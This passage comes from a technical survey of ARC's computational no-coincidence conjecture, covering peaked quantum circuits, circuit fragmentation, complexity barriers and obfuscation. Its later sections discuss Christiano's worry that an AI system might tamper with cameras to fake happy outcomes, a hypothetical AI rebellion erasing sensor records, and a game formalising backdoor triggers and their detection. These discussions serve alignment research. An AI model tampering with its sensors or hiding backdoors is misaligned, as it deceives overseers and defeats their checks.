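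Aaronson and Zhang could not explain this. Evidently the states that random circuits produce have some structure that a few layers can exploit. The effect also shrinks as the circuits grow. On n qubits, with n random layers and n/2 peaking layers, the average peak falls like 1.189⁻ⁿ, which is much slower than 2⁻ⁿ but still exponential. They extrapolate to a peak of about 0.0005 with 50 qubits, 50 random layers and 25 peaking layers. An experiment could detect that, but the circuit would be hard to find, because gradient descent stalls on large circuits as the gradient becomes vanishingly small. They also prove that getting a peak that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n from τ random layers takes at least about (τ/n)^0.19 peaking layers.

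### Whether random peaked circuits are trivial

Zhang (2025), in *Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits*, returned to the original draw and claimed to settle the problem, which he traces to Aaronson's survey talk *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (2022). Zhang draws a random circuit C, then draws more random circuits C′ of the same shape until one produces the same final state as C. Running C and then C′ backwards returns the starting string of zeros, so the combined circuit is peaked. The question is then whether C′ is the same circuit as C, perhaps written in a different form.

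For ideal random quantum operations, in which every possible operation is equally likely, Zhang proves that it is not. The condition fixes what C′ does to the string of zeros and leaves its action on everything else completely random. The combined circuit is therefore far from trivial, and no short circuit can replace it.

But ideal random operations need exponentially many gates. Random circuits of reasonable size only imitate them, in that averages of low-degree formulas come out the same. Such circuits form a k-design, the quantum counterpart of k-wise independence. Zhang argues that a k-design keeps this property after one imposes the condition, and deduces that the combined circuit needs about n × k gates, up to a logarithmic factor. He only sketches a proof that the k-design keeps the property, and this claim is false in general.

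Clifford circuits, a restricted family that ordinary computers can simulate, are a counterexample. They form a 3-design. Suppose that two of them send the string of zeros to the same state. Running one and then the other backwards gives a Clifford circuit that fixes the string of zeros, and every such circuit merely sends each bit string to another bit string, up to a phase. A random operation would spread each string over all the others. (This check is not in a published source.)

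But the condition is extraordinarily rare, and averages over a whole family give almost no information about the few members that satisfy it. The same is true of reversible circuits. If one draws a truly random permutation of 48-bit strings and keeps it only if it has P, the result has no structure beyond P itself. If one does the same with a random circuit at n = 16, then by the count above, P almost always holds for some reason that would not apply to a random permutation.

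A rough count for quantum circuits, also not from a published source, supports the same conclusion. An ideal random state on 56 qubits puts a tenth of its weight on a given string with probability of about 0.9 to the power 2⁵⁶, or roughly 2 to the power −10¹⁶. Suppose that C has 1,000 two-qubit gates and that each gate of C′ matches the corresponding gate of C closely enough for the two circuits to cancel. A two-qubit gate has 15 adjustable parameters, and each matches to one part in a thousand with probability of about 2 to the power −10, so all of them match with probability of about 2 to the power −150,000. Plain cancellation is therefore far more common than pure coincidence. Other structures may be more common than either, so the count does not show that most random peaked circuits are trivial. But it means that Zhang's result for ideal random operations cannot simply be applied to circuits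 that somebody could build.

Zhang also ran an optimiser from random starting points on 100 instances and found circuits C′ that had almost no overlap with C. These results show that non-trivial peaked circuits exist at small sizes, but not that such circuits are typical, because an optimiser does not sample evenly from all the solutions.

### Planted peaks and how they fell

Gharibyan, Zhang and colleagues planted the peak. They trained a shallow peaked circuit, which alone would be easy to analyse, and inserted a long circuit U followed by its inverse in the middle. This adds a great deal of depth without changing the output. They then tried to hide the insertion by slightly changing the parameters of small groups of gates and retraining them to perform the same operation, replacing other groups with differently arranged equivalents, and swapping qubits throughout the circuit.

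Their largest circuit had 56 qubits, 2,044 two-qubit gates and a peak of about 10%. Quantinuum's H2 quantum computer found the string in under two hours, although noise meant that only about five in 1,000 runs produced it. The classical methods they tried stopped working at around 700 gates, and they estimated that the largest circuits would take years even on a leading supercomputer. They did not prove that the disguise was secure. They compared it to cryptographic hash functions, which people trust because many attempts to break them have failed, and published the circuits as a challenge.

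The circuits resisted classical simulation for less than six months. Kremer and Dupuis (2026), in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, solved one with 1,917 two-qubit gates in 4,059 seconds on a single graphics processor, about half the time the quantum computer had needed. They describe it as the largest circuit for which Gharibyan's team claimed an advantage. They cut the circuit at its midpoint and worked outwards, absorbing gates from both sides into one compressed description. Because the two halves mirror each other, most of the incoming gates cancel and the description stays small.

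Gharibyan's team had also tried this attack, but it failed because the hidden swaps made the description grow out of control. Kremer and Dupuis added a step. Whenever the description got too big, they tried swapping the neighbouring qubits where it was largest and kept any swap that made it smaller. They then relabelled the rest of the circuit to match and continued. The hidden string turned up in about 110 of 1,000 samples from the result, close to the designed 10%. Kremer and Dupuis note that the method would stall on a random circuit with no mirror in it.

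This gives the conjecture some support. The mirror let the designers hide a deep circuit behind a known peak, and it was also the weakness that the attack found without their help. V would have an easier job than the attack did, because it would get the designers' choices as advice. But these circuits were all designed to be peaked, so the attack gives no direct evidence about circuits that are peaked though nobody designed them to be.

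Researchers have continued to look for better ways to disguise the properties they plant in circuits. *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation* (2026) hides a trained shallow peaked circuit among Clifford gates, but notes that it remains largely unknown whether peaked circuits can be both efficient to make and hard to simulate. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* presents a test, inspired by peaked circuits, that relies on assumptions instead of heuristics. The test is provably secure against classical cheating if a quantum form of indistinguishability obfuscation exists and if quantum computers outperform classical ones in a slightly stronger sense than the usual conjecture.

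### Aaronson's doubts

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a blog post based on a talk to the UK's AI safety institute, Aaronson (2025) returns to Christiano's question. He states it for a neural network that takes 2n bits and outputs n real numbers. You are given a network that either has random weights or has at least one positive output for every input. Is there advice that would convince you, with 99% confidence, that it is the second kind? The numbers are the same as for P, since a random network gives all negative outputs on about one in 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs.

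Aaronson says he is sceptical. He suspects that when a network does meet the unlikely condition, it might by default do so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He gives no argument for this, and adds that he likes the question because its answer would tell us something about how far people can hope to understand a network from its weights.

If inscrutable reasons are the default for reversible circuits at n = 16, as he suspects, they must be at least as common as carried bits. By the count above, at least one random circuit in 2⁹¹⁰ must then have P for an inscrutable reason. A reason that common would leave 99% of the circuit's description free, and cryptographic disguises leave much less of it free. Inscrutable reasons could still exist as rare exceptions, and a single infinite family of them would be enough to refute ARC's conjecture.

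Aaronson cautions that reversible circuits may be a poor guide to neural networks. Christiano chose them only because random networks were hard to handle, a difficulty Aaronson has been working on with John Dunbar, an undergraduate. Many random networks compute an almost constant function, and Christiano's question makes no sense for those. For random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, Aaronson and Dunbar showed that the outputs for different inputs become nearly unrelated exactly when the function each neuron applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but it does if one first subtracts its average. Researchers can use this result to choose which networks to ask Christiano's question about, but the question remains open.

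### Why some equivalent circuits have no short path between them

If somebody disguised a circuit by local rewriting, reversing their steps recovers a plainly structured circuit by replacing a few gates at a time with equivalent ones. For an arbitrary P-circuit, there may be no such steps, so a defender may not be able to use this method to reveal structure that nobody planted.

*Circuit complexity and functionality*, by Claudio Chamon, Andrei Ruckenstein, Eduardo Mucciolo and Ran Canetti, argues that unless NP equals coNP, some pairs of equivalent circuits of the same size have no short chain of small moves between them. Each move replaces k consecutive gates with k other gates that compute the same thing, so the circuit keeps its size and function. As with the steps of local mixing, a short chain of these moves certifies that two circuits are equivalent. If every equivalent pair of the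 same size had one, NP would equal coNP.

The paper describes this as fragmentation, meaning that the space of circuits splits into disconnected sectors. Its complexity argument proves slightly less, because an exponentially long chain of moves could still connect the circuits. In small cases the sectors really are disconnected. For example, suppose each gate may change only one wire. Adding wire a to b, then b to a, then a to b again swaps their contents. Starting by adding b to a also swaps them in three gates. If a move may replace only two neighbouring gates, neither circuit can change, because no other pair of gates has the same effect as any neighbouring pair in either circuit.

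Allowing three gates per move immediately connects these two versions, and larger moves generally connect more circuits. The paper asks whether the whole space becomes connected at some critical move size. It must, since a large enough move can replace the whole circuit, but such a move is no easier to check than the original claim. The argument about NP and coNP applies to moves of any size that V can check.

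The argument does rule out one kind of explanation, in which the advice gives a short chain of checkable moves from the given circuit to another circuit that obviously has P. If V required such advice, it would accept only circuits that have P. If it also accepted all of them, P would have short certificates.

The wrapper shows why other kinds survive. If the wrapper is put around a test D that never fires, it only flips the last n bits. A row of n gates that each flip one bit does the same, and it can be padded to the same length with gates that cancel in pairs. If there were always a short chain of moves from the wrapper to the padded row, the chain would prove that D never fires. So for some choices of D there is no short chain, unless NP equals coNP. V still accepts the wrapper when given a map of its layout. The two circuits can therefore each have a short explanation even when no short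 chain connects them.

The argument also concerns only the hardest cases. It proves that badly separated pairs exist without exhibiting one, and it does not show how common they are or whether randomly drawn P-circuits are among them. The paper conjectures that deciding whether two circuits lie in the same sector is itself hard. If a short chain connects them, advice could supply it to confirm that they share a sector, but no similar way is known to confirm that they don't.

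To use fragmentation as a refutation, a sceptic would need a P-circuit that has no recognisable structure and that no short chain of rewrites connects to a circuit with recognisable structure. Even that might not be enough, because V may accept a circuit for a feature unrelated to rewriting, as it does with a carried bit. Nobody has shown that such isolated P-circuits exist at large n, and the only known reason to think they don't is that P itself is improbable.

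## What a refutation would have to show

A sceptic has to prove that some P-circuits have no short explanation. Any such proof would also settle other open questions, which limits the form it can take.

### A disproof would separate NP from coNP

If NP equaled coNP, the property P would have short certificates and the conjecture would be true. Disproving the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP, a question that has been open for more than fifty years.

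The sceptic could try to refute a stronger form of the conjecture, which ought to be easier. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes that advice only slightly longer than the circuit is probably enough. Even if NP = coNP, certificates for the property P might be longer than that, so disproving this form would not by itself prove that NP ≠ coNP. It would still prove that P ≠ NP, because if those two complexity classes were equal, V could decide whether a circuit has the property P without any advice.

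Unconditional results are more realistic against restricted verifiers, such as those whose advice must be a proof in one particular weak proof system. The known results on random logical formulas are of this kind.

A refutation of the full conjecture will therefore probably start from an unproven assumption, as most of cryptography does. Because the refutation would imply that NP differs from coNP, the assumption must imply this too. The usual cryptographic assumptions are not known to do so. One-way functions imply that P differs from NP, but nobody has derived NP ≠ coNP from them, and indistinguishability obfuscation would be possible even if P equaled NP. A refutation needs an assumption about certificates, such as NP ≠ coNP itself or the existence of demi-bits.

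The best outcome for the sceptic would be a proof that the conjecture fails if NP ≠ coNP. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's own researchers think is false.

### Whether anyone could prove a counterexample

V may take any polynomial amount of time, so no single circuit can refute the conjecture. A refutation needs an infinite family of circuits with P whose shortest explanations grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the circuit. The reader whose argument resembled replay thought that nobody could prove a family to be such a counterexample, because a proof that the whole family has P would serve as advice for each circuit in it.

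The argument works if V can quickly check that a circuit belongs to the family. Let V accept a circuit when the advice is a proof, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that the circuit has P. If the axioms are consistent, V never accepts a circuit that lacks P, because running such a circuit on one bad input would prove the opposite. V therefore meets the 99% clause. For a circuit in the family, the advice consists of the sceptic's general proof and a check that the circuit belongs to the family. A general proof of a million characters takes about 8 million bits, far more than the 92,700 bits that describe a circuit at n = 16. But the proof stays the same length as n grows, and a circuit at n = 100 takes about 28 million bits.

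The argument also works if the sceptic's proof that the circuits have P depends on an unproven assumption A, though no published source makes this point. Let V accept proofs that use A as an extra axiom. If A is true, V accepts the whole family and still accepts only P-circuits, so the family is not a counterexample. If A is false, the sceptic's proof does not establish that the circuits have P.

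The argument fails when V can't check membership. Take any V that meets the 99% clause. For each n, let the family contain the alphabetically first P-circuit that V rejects whatever advice it gets, if there is one. Every member has P by definition, so the proof of this takes one line. But the proof is useless as advice, because confirming that a circuit belongs to the family requires confirming that it has P. Membership can also be hard to check because the circuits took too long to make.

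A sceptic may also prove something about most circuits in a family rather than all. Counting the seeds gives such a proof for the wrappers built from a random string t.

The argument also leaves room for the non-constructive refutation that Neyman described, which would show, without giving an example, that every V misses some P-circuit. The natural way to look for one is to argue by contradiction, assuming that some V satisfies the conjecture and using it to make short certificates for a problem thought to have none. P is such a problem, and V already accepts every P-circuit, so V's advice would be a certificate for P if V never accepted a circuit that lacks P.

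### Removing a verifier's mistakes

De Bona's amplification removes some of these mistakes in rounds. In each round, a translation f turns every mistake into a circuit that lacks P and every other circuit into one that has P. A stricter verifier then accepts a circuit C only if V accepts both C and f(C). *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* starts from a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, in which V may wrongly accept up to 1% of the random circuits that lack P.

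Nothing so far guarantees that V will reject the translation of even one mistake. V rejects most random circuits, but translations are not random. De Bona therefore adds an assumption called Reduction-Regularity. The assumption is that there is a fixed number δ > 0 such that, for any NP set L of circuits that lack P, containing at most 1% of all such circuits, there is a translation f for L with the following property. If one picks C at random and f(C) lacks P, then f(C) lies outside L with probability at least δ.

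Each round removes at least a fraction δ of the remaining mistakes, so after m rounds the error rate is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ. De Bona notes that some rounds may fail, as long as infinitely many succeed.

Each round also makes the verifier slower. If the translation takes time N^γ on a circuit of size N, then f(C) may have size N^γ, and V has to read all of it. Each round therefore multiplies the exponent in V's running time by γ, and m rounds multiply it by γᵐ. The table gives the figures for δ = 1/2 and γ = 2.

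| Error rate | Rounds | Exponent multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 |
| Below one in a thousand | 4 | 16 |
| Below one in a million | 14 | 16,384 |
| Below one in a billion | 24 | 16.8 million |

A verifier that took N² steps at the start would take about N^32,768 steps after 14 rounds. That is still polynomial, so under De Bona's assumption the conjecture implies its stronger version for any fixed error rate ε. But the running time grows exponentially in 1/ε. Hilton said that with running times this long, even a proof of the amplification without the extra assumption would not much reduce his confidence in the conjecture.

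A faster amplification would be a much bigger problem for ARC. In the discussion under his post, De Bona suggested that a stronger form of his assumption might make the running time grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), provided that the translations did not get slower from round to round. Neyman replied that this would produce a verifier that makes no mistakes. At n = 16 there are about 2 to the power 92,700 circuits, so if the error rate is below 2 to the power −92,700, V can't be wrong about any of them. At that error rate, log(1/ε) is only about 92,700, so the running time remains polynomial. V's advice would then be a true certificate for P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

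For anyone who believes that NP differs from coNP, this would be a refutation conditional on the stronger assumption. Neyman had not formed a view on De Bona's original assumption, but doubted that the conjecture could easily be shown equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona agreed that expecting the translations to stay equally fast was optimistic. If they slow down quickly enough, the running time is again exponential in 1/ε.

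De Bona also saw a possible weakness in the original assumption. Every mistake has some feature that persuades V, and the translation might produce only circuits with that feature. He answered that one could translate a mistake into a logical satisfiability problem and then into a circuit, which would probably remove the feature.

But the second translation adds a feature of its own, which nobody mentioned in the published exchange. The standard way to turn a satisfiability problem into a question about P is to build a wrapper, and V can recognize every wrapper by its layout and accept it. V would then accept the translation of every mistake, and the round would remove nothing. Disguising the wrapper doesn't help if V also accepts replay, where the advice consists of C and a short program that writes f(C) from C. Replay works if f(C) is noticeably longer than C and V has time to run the program.

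De Bona's assumption therefore requires a translation with output that V can't explain even when the advice describes exactly how the translation worked. The sceptic faces the same difficulty with planted circuits.

### Spreading hardness over random circuits

In the worst case, P is as hard as any property in coNP, but the conjecture limits V's mistakes only on random circuits. If some procedure could turn any circuit into a random one that has P exactly when the original does, a V that worked on random circuits could be made to work on all circuits.

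Procedures like this, called random self-reductions, exist for some problems. In the discrete logarithm problem, one is given a large prime, a number g and a power h of g, and has to find an exponent x for which gˣ leaves remainder h when divided by the prime. One can pick a random exponent r and multiply h by gʳ. The product is equally likely to be any power of g, and its exponent is x + r. Someone who can solve the problem for most powers of g can therefore solve it for every h, by solving it for the product and subtracting r.

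There is strong evidence that NP-complete problems don't have random self-reductions. Gilles Brassard found an early obstacle of this kind for one-way permutations. Each output of a permutation comes from exactly one input, so revealing that input certifies both "yes" and "no" answers to any question about it. If inverting the permutation were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP.

In 1993 Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow proved a more general result about non-adaptive reductions, which choose all their questions before they see any answers. If an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, then coNP is contained in NP/poly. Every property in coNP would then have short certificates, provided that the checker also receives one short helper string for each input length. The polynomial hierarchy, an infinite tower of classes built on top of NP, would also collapse to its third level,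 which few complexity theorists believe happens.

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, reached the same conclusion from a weaker premise. They considered self-correctors, which turn any algorithm that is right on most inputs into one of similar speed that is right on every input. Their result covers any input distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including that of ARC's random circuits. They conclude that, unless the hierarchy collapses, non-adaptive reductions can't derive the security of a one-way function from the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem.

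Their theorem covers P, because lacking P is an NP-complete property. There is also a simpler reason why P has no self-corrector for random circuits. Almost every random circuit lacks P, so an algorithm that always answers "lacks P" is right on nearly all of them. A self-corrector would turn it into an efficient algorithm that is right on every circuit, which would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable.

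By the usual standards, then, P is trivial on random circuits. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) describes results of Impagliazzo and Levin on a somewhat artificial NP problem. If that problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every efficiently samplable distribution. P on random circuits can't have this property unless all those other problems are easy on average too.

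V rejects most random circuits, but it also accepts every P-circuit when given suitable advice. So if V rejects a circuit whatever the advice, the circuit certainly lacks P. A sceptic might try to use this with a one-sided procedure that turns P-circuits into P-circuits and every other circuit into a uniformly random one. To convince someone that C has P, the sceptic would run the procedure on C and supply advice that makes V accept the result. Such advice always exists if C has P, and exists at most 1% of the time if C lacks P.

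This would be an Arthur–Merlin protocol for P. If the conjecture were true, every property in coNP would then have such a protocol, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. A sceptic with such a procedure could therefore refute the conjecture, assuming the hierarchy doesn't collapse.

However, the one-sided procedure would collapse the hierarchy even without V. The argument uses standard tools, although nobody seems to have published it for P:

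1. Arthur tosses a coin and keeps the result secret. Depending on the coin, he sends Merlin either the procedure's output for C or a fresh random circuit.
2. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, says which one he received.
3. If C has P, the output has P and a random circuit almost certainly lacks it, so Merlin can tell them apart.
4. If C lacks P, both are uniformly random, and Merlin can only guess. The chance that he guesses right 20 times in a row is below one in a million.

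Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert a protocol with secret coins into an ordinary Arthur–Merlin protocol. So P would again have an Arthur–Merlin protocol, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. If the hierarchy does not collapse, the sceptic's one-sided procedure doesn't exist.

A procedure whose outputs only look random to efficient tests would not be enough for a refutation if V has time to replay it, because V's advice can include the procedure's random choices.

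### What obfuscation can do

The theorems of Feigenbaum, Fortnow, Bogdanov and Trevisan concern reductions that work with any solver, however much computing power it uses. A reduction that relies on cryptography only has to work with efficient solvers, so the theorems may not apply to it.

Ilango and Lombardi, in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*, presented such reductions at the FOCS conference in 2025. They assume a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation, called subexponentially secure, which resists even attackers who run for much longer than polynomial time. Under this assumption, they show that circuit satisfiability, the problem of finding an input on which a circuit D fires, is about as hard on average as it is in the worst case:

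1. A standard method due to Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani reduces the problem to circuits that fire on exactly one input.
2. Pick a random string z and build a circuit that fires on x when D fires on the bitwise sum of x and z. If D fires only on 101 and z is 011, the new circuit fires only on 110. The firing input is now uniformly random, even though nobody needs to know where it was.
3. Obfuscate the new circuit. A simple circuit that compares its input with one random string computes a function of exactly the same kind, so no efficient algorithm can tell the obfuscations of the two apart.
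4. Suppose an algorithm can find the hidden string in an obfuscated comparison circuit, with probability ε. It must also find the firing input of the shifted D about as often. Adding z gives the firing input of D, and about 1/ε attempts are enough to make success likely.

If no algorithm for circuit satisfiability is much faster than trying every input, then no algorithm is much faster on these obfuscated circuits either. This transfers hardness from the worst case to the average case, but it doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, for three reasons.

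The hard circuits are outputs of an obfuscator, but the 99% clause is about random reversible circuits of a fixed shape. The result would help the sceptic only if even V could not distinguish the obfuscator's outputs from random reversible circuits, and local mixing is the only proposal that comes close to achieving this.

These circuits are also hard only for solvers without advice, whereas V can use advice to replay the obfuscator. An earlier construction by Komargodski and colleagues, which Ilango and Lombardi improve on, shows this especially clearly. Its hard problem is to find the random choices an obfuscator made in producing a given program, and those choices are the advice V uses.

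Finally, each of the circuits fires somewhere, and the difficulty is finding where. But P-circuits correspond to tests that never fire, and the difficulty is certifying that they never do.

In some of their other results, Ilango and Lombardi do assume that certifying that a circuit with n inputs never outputs 1 takes close to 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, even with the best possible certificate. They consider this plausible because nobody has found a method much better than brute force. Together with obfuscation, the assumption gives pseudorandom generators on which no attack without advice does much better than guessing seeds. The result doesn't cover attacks with advice, even though the assumption concerns tests that receive it.

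An earlier theorem by Ilango, Li and Williams is a closer model for what a sceptic would like to prove. They showed that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists and NP differs from coNP, then range avoidance, the task of finding a string that a given circuit cannot output, is hard. To see why, suppose an efficient deterministic algorithm A always succeeds. To certify that D never fires, choose a string y and obfuscate a circuit that outputs y if D fires and all zeros otherwise.

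If D fires on some input, y is a possible output, so A never returns y. If D never fires, the circuit always outputs zeros, and A can't distinguish it from an obfuscated circuit that doesn't depend on y. On that circuit, a random m-bit y matches A's output with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the obfuscation is secure enough, A must return y about as often on the circuit built from D, so some choice of y and of the obfuscator's random bits makes A return y. Anyone can check this by rerunning the obfuscator and A, so the choice is a short certificate that D never fires. If A existed, every property in coNP would have such certificates.

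A sceptic cannot simply put V in A's place, because V may be wrong on 1% of random circuits, whereas A is never wrong on any circuit. Suppose the sceptic obfuscates a wrapper around D and V accepts the result. This proves that D never fires only if V rejects every obfuscated wrapper whose D does fire. But obfuscated wrappers are so rare among random circuits that V can accept all of them and still meet the 99% clause. No known method turns an arbitrary D that fires on some input into a circuit that V must reject.

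### Whether a true conjecture could be proved

The conjecture may be as hard to prove as to disprove. The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the set theory axioms that underlie most of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out every P-circuit that arises by chance. The expected number of such circuits is tiny, but that does not prove there are none.

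ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular V that probably satisfies the conjecture, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. The claim that a particular V works resembles Goldbach's conjecture in that it covers infinitely many cases, each of which a finite computation can check. If V fails, it either rejects a specific P-circuit or accepts too many circuits at a specific n. Checking that case would prove the failure in ZFC, even if the check took longer than the age of the universe. So if somebody showed that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that this V works, it would follow that V does work.

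This reasoning does not extend to the full conjecture, which only requires that some V works. Disproving it requires showing that every V fails. ZFC might prove separately that each V fails without proving that they all fail, so the conjecture could be false even if it is independent of ZFC.

Nobody has shown that it is independent, and forcing, the best-known method for proving independence, would not help. Paul Cohen invented forcing to show that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. Forcing builds new versions of the mathematical universe in which such statements can change from true to false, but every version has the same finite circuits, and the same facts hold about them. Gödel's methods apply to statements about finite objects, but nobody has connected them to P-circuits.

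If ARC is right, the evidence for a particular V would have to resemble the evidence for a block cipher, which users trust because many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Breaking V would mean finding a P-circuit and showing that no advice makes V accept it.

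## Explanations that exist but cannot be found

Even if everyone trusted the verifier V, someone would still have to supply the advice, and the conjecture requires only that suitable advice exists. A sceptic can therefore accept that every P-circuit has a short explanation but argue that cryptography will sometimes prevent anyone from finding it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use explanations, so it needs to be able to find them. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three steps: define an explanation formally, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened because of a particular explanation. ARC had some intuition for why the first and last steps should be possible, but none for finding explanations, which it called the natural candidate for the main technical risk. Another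 ARC summary is more hopeful, describing the search for explanations, once they are defined, as a well-posed problem with a plausible argument for tractability. However, a well-posed search problem can still be intractable, and inverting a one-way function is an example.

Finding explanations has remained ARC's central task. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director made techniques for finding them the main focus of the next six months. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series by a former ARC researcher who became sceptical of the agenda, sets out its main difficulties and devotes one post to finding explanations.

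### A one-line proof that nobody can find

The following example uses standard parts, but no published source applies them to P-circuits. Let f be a one-way permutation on n-bit strings, so that every such string t equals f(x) for exactly one x, the preimage of t. A hard-core bit b is easy to compute from x, but no efficient algorithm can guess it from f(x) noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

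For example, let f(x) be the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 11, for x from 1 to 10. Then f rearranges the numbers from 1 to 10, with f(4) = 5 and f(8) = 3. With a large enough prime in place of 11, and a suitable number in place of 2, nobody knows how to invert f efficiently. Whether x is even is not a hard-core bit, because it is easy to compute from f(x). In the example, f(x) raised to the power 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11 exactly when x is even. But Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proved in the 1980s that whether x lies in the upper half of its range is a hard-core bit, provided that f is hard to invert. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin later showed how to obtain a hard-core bit from any one-way function. Their bit is whether x has an odd number of ones among a randomly chosen, publicly announced set of its binary digits.

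For each string t, let D fire on x when f(x) = t and b(x) = 1. Only the preimage of t can meet the first condition. If the preimage's hard-core bit is 0, D never fires and the wrapper around D has P. If the bit is 1, D fires on that single input and the wrapper lacks P. In the small example, t = 5 gives a circuit with P because its preimage, 4, is in the lower half of the range. The preimage of t = 3 is 8, which is in the upper half, so that circuit lacks P. About half of all strings t give a circuit with P, since otherwise one could guess b well by always choosing its more common value.

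When the circuit has P, the preimage of t proves it in one line. Anyone can check that f maps the preimage to t and that its hard-core bit is 0, and since f is a permutation, no other input can make D fire. For t = 5 the whole proof is the number 4. When the circuit lacks P, the preimage proves that too. By contrast, a wrapper around a string without a seed may have a good reason for P but no short proof.

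Finding the proof, however, requires inverting f. Anyone who could tell whether the circuit has P for noticeably more than half of all t could also guess the hard-core bit, which is supposed to be infeasible. A maker who picks x at random and computes t from it knows the proof, but if the maker picks t at random, nobody knows it. Since f is a permutation, both methods make every t equally likely, so nobody can tell from the circuit which one the maker used.

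V doesn't need the preimage. It can accept the circuit given a map of its layout, as with any other wrapper, and that map is easy to find. V then accepts every P-circuit in the family and still meets the 99% clause, because wrappers are very rare among random circuits.

But V accepts the circuits whose hidden bit is 1 just as readily, so its acceptance gives no information about which half t lies in. By ARC's surprise accounting, the layout explains all but one of the 94,500 bits of surprise in P at n = 16, and the remaining bit is the hard-core bit. A reasonable estimate of the chance that the circuit has P is 50%, and on average over t no efficient method can do noticeably better. The conjecture is true of this family, but the explanations it predicts do not settle whether any given circuit has P.

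### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Paul Christiano worried about a similar problem in the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. Suppose an AI system chooses actions by predicting what cameras will show. The cameras may show smiling people because the people are happy or because somebody has tampered with the cameras. ARC hoped that when two sufficiently different mechanisms produce the same output, an efficient algorithm can always tell which one produced it.

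Christiano's main example of how this might fail is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test q, one picks a random number a below q and checks that a^q leaves remainder a when divided by q. Every prime passes, and nearly all composite numbers fail. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

A number q always passes the test if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides q − 1 for each prime factor p. This is trivial for a prime, because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes by coincidence, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. If somebody uses the test as a definition of "prime" and asks a computer for a prime above 3 that is a multiple of 3, the computer returns 561, because no such prime exists. Similarly, an AI system that searches for actions that lead to pictures of happy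 people may tamper with the cameras if that is easier than making people happy.

Better tests distinguish the two cases. The Rabin–Miller test does so by looking at intermediate powers. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 other than 1 and −1, which would be impossible if 561 were prime. Christiano worries that a learning process might find the Fermat test without finding a better one. Humanity was in that position until the 1970s. He would have been more optimistic about the general hope if someone had found an automatic way to turn the Fermat test into a stronger one, such as a short instruction about which parts to randomise.

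Christiano knew of no function that outputs 1 for two clearly different reasons where there is no known efficient way to tell which reason applies. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of ARC's hope is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He thought a claim about all circuits was too striking to believe without strong evidence, and the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence while nobody could define "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

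The hard-core bit does not provide the missing counterexample. No efficient algorithm can separate the strings t whose hidden bit is 0 from those whose hidden bit is 1, so no efficient circuit that reads t can behave noticeably differently on the two kinds. If it did, its output could be used to guess the bit. A counterexample needs a hidden difference that affects the output but that no efficient algorithm can detect. Christiano found this combination odd, though the Fermat test comes close, since its result depends on how a number factorises without revealing the factors.

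He discussed three ways to prevent tampering if some mechanisms are indistinguishable:

- People could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the intended task. But a successful AI rebellion could erase whatever the sensors had recorded, and Christiano disliked relying on a lasting balance of physical power.
- People could make sensors robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, then look for systems that are trying to tamper. But the part of a system that proposes plans might be as unable to distinguish the two cases as the part that predicts results.
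- Researchers could define what it means for a system to know that it is tampering, and check that real systems understand their situation well enough to know. Christiano called this a vague catch-all.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would not solve the problem by itself, because researchers cannot find an efficient test for tampering if none exists.

### Defending against backdoors

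Obfuscation does provably defeat detection in a problem that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor is a change to a function that alters its output on a secret input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. They define a game:

1. The attacker picks a probability distribution over inputs and an original function from an agreed class.
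2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the class, which must differ from the original on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the second function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender's only advantage is that the attacker doesn't choose the trigger. If the attacker did, they could use any two functions that differ on a single input, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

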